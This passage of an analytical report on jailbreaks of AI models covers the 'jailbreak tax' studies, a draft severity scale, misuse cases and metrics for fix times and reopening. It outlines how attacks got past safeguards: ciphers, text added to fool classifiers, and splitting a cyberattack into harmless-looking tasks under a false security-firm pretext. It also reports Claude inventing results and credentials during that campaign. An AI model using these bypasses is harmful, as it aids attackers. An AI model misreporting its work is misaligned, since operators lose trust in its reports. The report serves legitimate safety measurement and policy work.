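### Whether jailbroken answers are correct

Few people are qualified to judge whether a bomb design would work, and researchers can't build one to find out. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safeguards, rewording school arithmetic to be about bombs and other alarming subjects. To check that rewording had not made the questions unanswerable, they wrote a second version about unicorns and magic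 potions and kept only the questions that the model got right in that version.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions.

The jailbroken accuracy counts only the requests the model answered, so it corresponds to P(Q | B) in the chain. Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Automated methods such as PAIR and TAP produced the highest figures, on mathematics. Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, so the refusal training itself could not have removed much ability.

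Attack success rates can therefore rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly when unrestricted, a jailbreak that always gets an answer but carries a 92% tax produces correct answers to about 7% of questions. A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards only half the time, but carries no tax, produces correct answers to 45%.

Stronger safeguards push attackers toward more convoluted prompts, so an operator might find the tax reassuring. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tax persists as models improve. The Anthropic researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher.

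When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7% and still beat an unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions. Stronger models lost less partly because they can read ciphers that weaker ones can't. Losses were larger on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. Zhu and colleagues treat that pattern as suggestive because there were only five sets.

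They also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute that got past Anthropic's classifiers. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The automated attack adds text that misleads the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally. Refining the attack to evade the classifier more reliably did not reduce accuracy further.

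For each jailbreak, the researchers reported the best result from ten ways of asking the question, but a real attacker would have to find the best way themselves. A multiple-choice test also lists the right answer among the options, while somebody following a laboratory procedure has to notice unaided that a step is wrong. Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model takes a series of actions, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on degraded answers when arguing that a model is safe, and this advice is more credible because it is awkward for an AI company to publish.

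### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

A correct answer may still add nothing to what the attacker already has. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which centers on whether a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. Anthropic is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale applies to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and graders score each one on four axes.

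| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | Expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

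The sum of the scores places the jailbreak on one of five severity levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Capability gain counts for more than the other axes. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy and widely known it is. A jailbreak also scores lower on this axis if it produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which of them work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. For jailbreaks with some capability gain, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, when the operator has no quick way to block the technique or when the model has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

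Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging library used by a huge number of programs. In two of its hypothetical examples, somebody jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreaks provide a real capability gain. In a third, somebody gets the same behavior from a model today, but the gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

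A hospital that never updated Log4j is as open to attack through Log4Shell as it was in 2021. The danger from a software flaw depends mainly on the machines that still have it, while the CJS level of a jailbreak depends on what other people's tools can do.

A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall to zero without a fix. Suppose a jailbreak discovered in January gets a model to find flaws that no other tool can find. In April another company releases a free model that finds them too, and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. In July the operator puts a much stronger model behind the same safeguards, the jailbreak still works, and its severity jumps. A lifecycle record would show continuous exposure from January onward, even though the jailbreak was harmless between April and July. The results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the July jump could be larger than the difference in ability between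 the two models, because a stronger model also loses less of its ability when jailbroken.

Comparing each jailbreak with other tools is difficult when several models are weak at once. Suppose two companies' models can both write a dangerous exploit, and each has a known jailbreak. If a rival's jailbroken model counts as an existing tool, each jailbreak adds nothing to the other, so both score CJS-0 and neither company has a reason to fix its jailbreak quickly. Yet if both companies fixed their jailbreaks, attackers would lose the capability. Timm and colleagues warn that if one model refuses them, terrorists could shop around for another. A scale meant to guide repairs across the industry would need to treat such jailbreaks as a group.

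### Developers as graders

Deciding what counts as an existing tool takes judgment, and a developer that grades its own jailbreaks has an incentive to choose a comparison that makes them look less serious. Under the rule on zero capability gain, that choice determines the grade. Anthropic called the Fable 5 jailbreak minor largely because its own tests showed that weaker models could do the same things.

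Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object to developers applying such scales without outside involvement. They argue that admitting to a universal jailbreak damages a company's reputation, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Companies with reporting programs often grade submissions against rubrics that the researchers cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published rubrics and appeals to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often it did. The independent organization they propose would eventually do the grading.

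Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern and compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A scale owned by the companies it evaluates would have the same credibility problem as a software vendor that scores its own flaws, as some vendors do. The article suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Its author also has a stake, as a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities.

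Outsiders could not easily take over all of the grading. To measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's performance, they would need access similar to that of Zhu and colleagues, who ran their agentic test on a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not trained to refuse. But outsiders can check particular claims. According to Resilient Cyber, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified the block rate that Anthropic reported for Fable 5's new classifier.

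### Jailbreaks in documented misuse

Cases of real misuse show what happens after a bypass and how often attackers need one. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied how Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency based in Nigeria, used AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the study, published in July 2026, is based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. The group used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign operatives came to its camps to teach commanders how to prompt and jailbreak the models. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes one session with around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

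Jailbreaks were necessary for only part of what the group did. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* explains that safeguards conflict with requests for help with explosives but not with questions about logistics and vehicle repair. One commander called the restrictions manageable, and when a model refused, members could invent an innocent reason for asking or try a different model. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, writes that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards." But one faction also used AI to work out how to jump motorcycles over the trenches around fortified bases, a question there is little reason for safeguards to block. ASIS International also cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which AI models refused only 57% of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

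The interviews are strong evidence that a violent group sought this help and acted on it. They are weaker evidence that AI made the group more capable, because former members can recall what they asked and did but not what would have happened without AI. Most of the AI use dates from 2024, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges the study's limitations and that, for now, AI may help such groups only with planning attacks and troubleshooting.

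Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which a bypass was essential. In September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. This is a jailbreak in the sense used here, although it needed no strange wording. Moussouris worried about a similar case, in which an attacker's request looks the same as a defender's.

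Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an exploit, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including login credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down even after they had bypassed the safeguards.

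Other attackers get around account controls without needing a new prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The activity blended in with the traffic of the keys' legitimate owners. The activist tracked 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and at least 14 of them suffered intrusions into their internal systems. Replacing a stolen key ends that access, but the replacement date would not appear in any history of jailbreaks.

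Some operations got the help they wanted from a model but still achieved little. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them.

In the cyber operations, by contrast, the attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. According to Anthropic, AI let one person do work that used to take a team. A grader using the CJS scale who asks only whether another tool could find the same flaw might record no capability gain, even when the jailbreak saves an attacker months of labor. But the draft gives its highest capability score to jailbreaks that significantly accelerate experts' work where misuse would have severe consequences, so graders have grounds to count the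 time saved.

Larger collections of cases are better evidence of what attackers want than of how often they succeed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that posed at least a medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

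The risk score combines the attacker's apparent intent and skill, the model's potential contribution, and actual or possible damage, so its rise does not measure harm. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. The data cannot show what share of successful jailbreaks led to an attack, because they leave out misuse Anthropic never noticed and people who got a forbidden answer and did nothing with it.

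### Unused flaws and jailbroken agents

Most software flaws never lead to a known attack either, which weakens the contrast with jailbreaks. In November 2026, the database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used had evidence of exploitation for 3,690 of its 418,263 CVE records (0.9%). The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because attackers do not announce what they exploit. Working attack code is uncommon too. Householder and colleagues, whose study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarize, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVE identifiers (about 4%).

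Even recorded exploitation does not always mean that somebody was harmed. For 875 of the exploited vulnerabilities, the earliest evidence is a detection by a honeypot (a decoy computer set up to attract attacks) or a sinkhole (a server that captures malicious traffic). An attack on a decoy shows that criminals are using the flaw, but a decoy has no real users who could be harmed.

A software flaw also leads to harm only through several steps. Somebody has to write an exploit, choose to use it, and find a machine that still has the flaw. Security teams learned to take these steps into account. According to Resilient Cyber, US federal agencies long set repair deadlines by CVSS score, which doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, but a government directive has since replaced that approach. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit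 a given flaw in the next 30 days.

A software exploit that succeeds against a real target has completed the steps leading to harm, whereas a jailbreak that produces advice still has most of those steps ahead. Outsiders can also observe software attacks on decoys and victims' networks, which lets them estimate that attackers have used about 1% of known flaws. They cannot see attacks on a hosted model, because those pass through the operator's servers. Nobody can calculate a comparable percentage for jailbreaks, and any such percentage would depend on what counts as one jailbreak.

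Agents remove the first of these differences. When a jailbroken agent breaks into a company's network, it carries out the attack itself, so nobody has to read its answer and decide whether to act. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is a different kind of event from using the same technique on an agent with access to a company's production systems. A jailbreak's severity therefore depends on what the model is connected to, and the operator's customers often decide that.

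A more autonomous agent does not necessarily do more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a person directed every step. An agent's errors also accumulate over a long task. If an attack needs ten steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten only about 35% of the time, unless it notices its mistakes and tries again. Better models make fewer errors and recover from more of them, so this protection is likely to shrink.

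Like software exploitation, an intrusion by a jailbroken agent at least has a date, a victim and evidence that investigators can examine. It also has two causes. If the agent enters a hospital's network through an unpatched server, either a patch or a better safeguard on the model might have prevented the attack. The hospital's investigators will record the exploitation of a software vulnerability, while the AI company will record the misuse of its model, so adding the two records together would count the same harm twice.

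## Which lifecycle quantities can be measured for jailbreaks

Some lifecycle dates apply to jailbreaks as they do to software flaws. If a researcher emails a jailbreak to an AI developer on 5 March, that is the report date, regardless of how people define a single jailbreak. Researchers can determine other dates only after they choose what counts as one jailbreak and the success rate below which it no longer works. Three quantities have no counterpart for jailbreaks, but for each, another measurement can answer much the same practical question.

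| Quantity | Does it carry over? | What to measure for jailbreaks | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | No counterpart | First model or safeguard version on which the jailbreak works | Developers, and outsiders who tested at the time |
| Discovery | With a unit and threshold | Date of the first confirmed success, and the effort spent | The finder |
| Report to the developer | Yes | The same date as in software | The finder and the developer |
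| Public disclosure | Yes | The same date as in software | Anyone |
| First observed misuse | With a unit and threshold | Earliest match in stored traffic | The developer |
| Fix | With a unit and threshold | First date on which the success rate is below the threshold | The developer, and outsiders who retest |
| End of life | No counterpart | Success rate on each later version, until the model's retirement | Developers, and outsiders who run replay tests |
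| Time to fix | With a unit and threshold | Days from report to fix, and total days open | The developer, sometimes the finder |
| Rediscovery rate | With a unit and threshold | Share of families that a second finder reports independently | Developers' reporting programs |
| Remaining stock | No counterpart | Effort or money needed to find the next jailbreak | Testers and developers |

If the unit is a family of jailbreaks, its discovery, report and disclosure dates are those of the first variant. The date the family counts as fixed also depends on which variants are tested, how many attempts are made and what rate of false positives is acceptable.

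### Introduction, misuse and rediscovery

Researchers can date the first model version on which a jailbreak works, but not the jailbreak's introduction, because nobody adds a jailbreak to a model the way a programmer adds a flaw to a program on a particular day. The jailbreak may even be older than the model, as with the DeepSeek prompt that worked unchanged on a later release.

Outsiders can rarely find out afterward when a jailbreak started working. With ordinary software, they can often download old releases and check which ones have the flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users of most hosted models can't see which version they are using and can't reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. Someone who finds a jailbreak in June therefore can't test it against May's safeguards unless the developer has kept a copy and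 grants access.

The first misuse of a jailbreak should be easier to date than the first misuse of a software vulnerability, at least for the developer. Bilge and Dumitras had to search logs from 11 million computers to find old zero-day attacks, whereas every use of a hosted model passes through its operator's servers. Once a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can search its stored traffic for earlier uses.

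That search can cover only the conversations the developer still stores. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for Fable 5 for 30 days. If a developer with that policy receives a report on day 100 of a model's life and the oldest match it finds is from day 70, the misuse began on day 70 or earlier. The developer would also have to decide what counts as a match. A search for the exact prompt misses other variants, while a classifier meant to catch all the variants will flag some innocent conversations.

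The rediscovery rate depends on how the developer groups reports. If it sorts 40 reports into 25 families, and two or more researchers independently reported each of five families, the rate is 20%. Secrecy makes rediscovery easier to measure, because Herr and colleagues could detect a second finder of a software flaw only until the flaw became public, whereas a jailbreak covered by a nondisclosure agreement may stay unpublished. But once the developer blocks a jailbreak, nobody else can find it working. A developer that blocks jailbreaks quickly will therefore have a lower rediscovery rate than a slower one, even if outsiders search equally hard, so the rate is meaningful only alongside how long each family kept working.

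### States that can recur

A jailbreak can start working again after a fix, so its record has to allow for reopening. For example, a jailbreak family could count as open when its success rate is above 50%, reduced between 10% and 50%, closed below 10%, and reopened if the rate later rises above 10%. The jailbreak described earlier, with monthly success rates of 80%, 80%, 35%, 5% and 20%, would be open for two months, reduced for one, closed for one and reopened in the fifth. Cattell and colleagues note that machine learning models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so these cutoffs are a convention.

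Even occasional reopening changes the long-run arithmetic. Suppose, with only two states, that an open family has a 50% chance of closing in any month and a closed one has a 5% chance of reopening. The share of time the family is open tends toward

reopening chance / (closing chance + reopening chance) = 0.05 / 0.55,

or about 9%. In a model where "patched" is permanent, the share would be zero.

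Because old jailbreak families accumulate, a developer could block every new jailbreak immediately and still be exposed most of the time. If 20 old families reopened independently and each was open 9% of the time, an average of 1.8 would be open at any time, and the chance that at least one was open would be 85%.

Those percentages are invented, and nobody has published a reopening rate for a large set of jailbreaks. Developers may already have the data to calculate one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods. The reopening rate for a release is the share of previously closed jailbreaks that work again in such a test.

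The Kaplan-Meier method can't handle repeated reopenings. Engineers who study machines that break down repeatedly use the mean cumulative function, which estimates the average number of breakdowns per machine by a given age. For jailbreaks, one would divide the number of families that reopen at each date by the number under observation, and add the results.

If one of ten families reopens three months after its first fix, the running total is 0.1 reopenings per family. If testers then stop checking two of the others and one of the remaining eight reopens in month 5, the total rises by 1/8 to 0.225. The eight include the family that reopened in month 3, because it can close and reopen again.

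### Effort and money as a second clock

Calendar time is a good measure of how quickly a developer responds to a report, but not of how hard jailbreaks are to find, because a month in which nobody searches looks the same as a month of failed searches. Attempts, hours of skilled work or money are better measures of that difficulty. FAR.AI, for example, estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak.

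OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how robust the model is to a given number of jailbreak attempts. OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt their strategy to the model's answers over several turns. The model succeeds at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Plotting the success rate against n gives a survival curve, with attempts in place of days. OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers, so the curve describes only one layer of the safeguards.

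Hours of work can be used in the same way. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives two very different figures. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, whereas testers of Anthropic's newer classifiers had found none in more than 1,700 hours.

If the hazard per hour is constant, the rule of three implies that the testers of Anthropic's classifiers would find at most about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. The six-hour figure is imprecise, because one success after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from under 2 hours to about 240. The two ranges still don't overlap, but hours are comparable only when the searchers have similar skills and tools, and AISI's specialists may accomplish more in an hour than the average participant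 in a bounty program.

Developers can best track the effort spent searching for jailbreaks, because they do so much of the searching. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 and planned to continue automated attacks throughout its deployment. If it published the number of new jailbreak families found per 100,000 GPU hours, outsiders could see whether new families were becoming harder to find. The studies of whether software runs out of flaws lacked this kind of data.

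### Six new families a year

The earlier exposure calculation uses Little's law, under which the average number of jailbreaks open at once equals the arrival rate, λ, times the mean time each stays open, W. The law holds for almost any pattern of arrivals, as long as the long-run averages are stable.

If outsiders find six new universal families a year and each stays open for one month, then

6 per year × 1/12 of a year = 0.5 open on average.

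Calculating the chance that at least one is open requires the stronger assumption that arrivals are Poisson, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate. The chance is then 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%.

If every family has three variants and the developer records each one as a separate arrival, there are 18 arrivals a year and an average of 1.5 open at a time. That average is correct as a count of variants, but the same formula now gives a 78% chance that at least one is open, which is too high. The three variants of a family arrive and close together, so attackers still have a working jailbreak only 39% of the time.

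Reopening causes an error in the other direction. If half the families later reopen for two months, each family is open for an average of two months in total. The average number open at once is then 1, and the chance that at least one is open is 63%. A developer that counted only the time until each family's first fix would still report 39%.

A developer with a complete record of when each family was open can count the days on which at least one was open, so it doesn't need the Poisson formula.

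### Why model releases matter

Stable long-run averages are hard to find because developers replace their models every few months and jailbreak discoveries cluster after a release. SC Media reports that at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release, although OpenAI and outsiders had already tested it for about 5,000 hours.

If families arrive in bunches, the share of time with at least one open changes, but the average number open does not. Suppose the six families arrived at two releases, three at each, and all stayed open for exactly one month. The average would still be 0.5, but attackers would have an open family in only two months of the year, or 17% of the time, and would have three to choose from in those months. An annual figure would not show that exposure was certain in the month after each release.

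A new model can also be vulnerable to many old jailbreaks at once. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes how 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws, tests its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. The program found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early because Anthropic suspended the model, so 11 is a minimum. All 11 worked on the day Fable 5 was released, with no new discovery needed.

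The fall from 130 to 11 is encouraging, but 0DIN does not give the size of its catalog, the success rate at which it counts a jailbreak as working, or how many of the 11 had failed on Opus 4.8. If none had, about 12% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were known to work on Fable 5. If some had, those jailbreaks reopened, and the share that carried over was below 12%. A table with one row per jailbreak and one column per model would show which jailbreaks carried over and which reopened.

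A new release can also change safeguards so much that one average can't describe both the old model and the new one. OpenAI reports that in its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

Even when jailbreak families arrive at a regular rate, the number open takes time to reach a steady state. If six families arrive a year and each stays open for six months, Little's law gives an average of three open at a time. A model that starts with none open and is retired after six months would average only 1.5. Developers could avoid these problems by reporting exposure separately for each model version and each period since release, such as the first week, the rest of the first month and each later month.

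### Reporting channels

Most of the dates needed for these calculations are either in developers' private records or were never recorded. Davies, whose AISI team helps developers fix jailbreaks, acknowledges that the state of jailbreaks is hard to track from outside.

Many developers don't invite reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Eleven vendors mentioned jailbreaking, and only three of them accepted it as an eligible vulnerability.

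The vendors' reasons for excluding various AI problems resemble the lifecycle assumptions that jailbreaks fail to meet. Five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility, two said the problems were impossible to patch, and eight cited too little demonstrable impact. Google argued that jailbreaks may be impossible to mitigate completely and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The second argument makes sense in a program meant to protect customers from one another, but it leaves out anyone the user goes on to harm.

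Because of these policies, the number of reports a company receives is a poor measure of how many jailbreaks people have found. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Reports will therefore cluster around the campaigns, even if outsiders find jailbreaks at a steady rate.

Nondisclosure agreements then keep the results private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI terms that cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's program for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may not disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. In traditional software disclosure, the finder kept a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor fixed it, but could share it privately with other affected companies.

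Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions could help an attacker. But the dates of reports and fixes needn't be secret, since they don't reveal how to carry out the attack. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The program doesn't pay for reports.

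Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid creating records such as dated acknowledgements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

Forms for reporting AI flaws often omit details that a lifecycle record would need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open-ended field. If a reported prompt later stops working, nobody can tell without the original version whether the model has changed since the report.

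FLARE-AI, an open-source tool built by Longpre and colleagues, starts with a few questions to classify the flaw and then displays only the relevant fields, six of which are required. It produces a standardized report that the user can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. If people adopt it, it will be much easier to establish when several companies learned of a shared jailbreak. But the form is filled in at the time of reporting, so the fix date has to come later from the developer or somebody who retests the jailbreak.

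### Published times from report to fix

For software, such times are easy to find. Project Zero, the Google team that searches for flaws in widely used products, publishes a table with the date it reported each flaw, the date of the fix and the number of days between them. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI's role in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives vendors 120 days to fix the flaws it reports. Among flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. All of these medians fall shortly before the deadline, which suggests that vendors schedule their repairs around it.

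AI developers publish vulnerability lifecycle figures for software made by others. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models found in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. No AI developer appears to publish an equivalent series for jailbreaks of its own models.

A few individual cases have nearly all the data needed, but each lacks something. For Fable 5, the date when Anthropic first received Amazon's report is missing. Sources also disagree about which jailbreak led to the suspension. Hall attributes it to one published by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, while Anthropic attributes it to the one in Amazon's report.

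After AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI shipped several updates, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reports. The date of the last update is therefore the date of an attempted fix, not a confirmed one.

In an earlier collaboration, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product's engineering, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by further training its classifiers. A single median repair time would combine fixes that involve very different amounts of work.

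Barton-Cooper's report to xAI provides a censored observation of response time. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to the company, with screenshots of harmful answers, and received only an automated response. No person had replied by the time he and Gleave published their article in August 2026, so the response time was at least nine months. The case gives no lower bound on the time to fix, because xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without telling him.

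Any published series of fix times would need to include reports that remain unfixed. If a developer receives five reports, fixes three after 2, 5 and 9 days, and has not fixed the other two after 90 days, the median for the fixed reports is 5 days, but the Kaplan-Meier median for all five is 9. With one more unfixed report, half the reports would still be open after 90 days, while the median for the fixed reports would remain 5.

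### Proposals for a shared record

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies of a jailbreak at the same time, then keep it secret for a limited period while the developers fixed it. Participating developers would fund rewards for people who find jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988.

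CNAS proposes that the US government do much of this work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Their tests would be better evidence of a fix than the developer's own announcement, especially if repeated after each update. But the agencies would decide what to disclose, so the public might see little of the data. Anthropic has already promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

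The format of the records is a smaller problem. Publishers of software vulnerability records can already attach separate dates for when someone reported a flaw, when the vendor acknowledged it and when a fix became available. But Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found no report date for any of the exploited flaws they studied, so having a field for a date doesn't guarantee that anyone will fill it in. A jailbreak record would also need fields for the model and safeguard versions, the variants tested, the number of attempts and the success rate on each date.

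Frequency is the hardest of the clearinghouse's three statistics to interpret, because it depends on how many people search and whether the developer lets them report what they find. Suppose testers report 12 jailbreak families for one model after 3,000 hours and four for another after 200 hours. The first model has three times as many reports, but the second is easier to jailbreak, because testers found families five times as fast (20 per 1,000 hours compared with four).

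Asking finders how long they searched would correct only part of this, because someone who spends 100 hours and finds nothing has no reason to file a report. Medical researchers register trials in advance to address a similar problem, that trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. A clearinghouse could similarly enroll some testers before they begin and record their hours whether or not they succeed.
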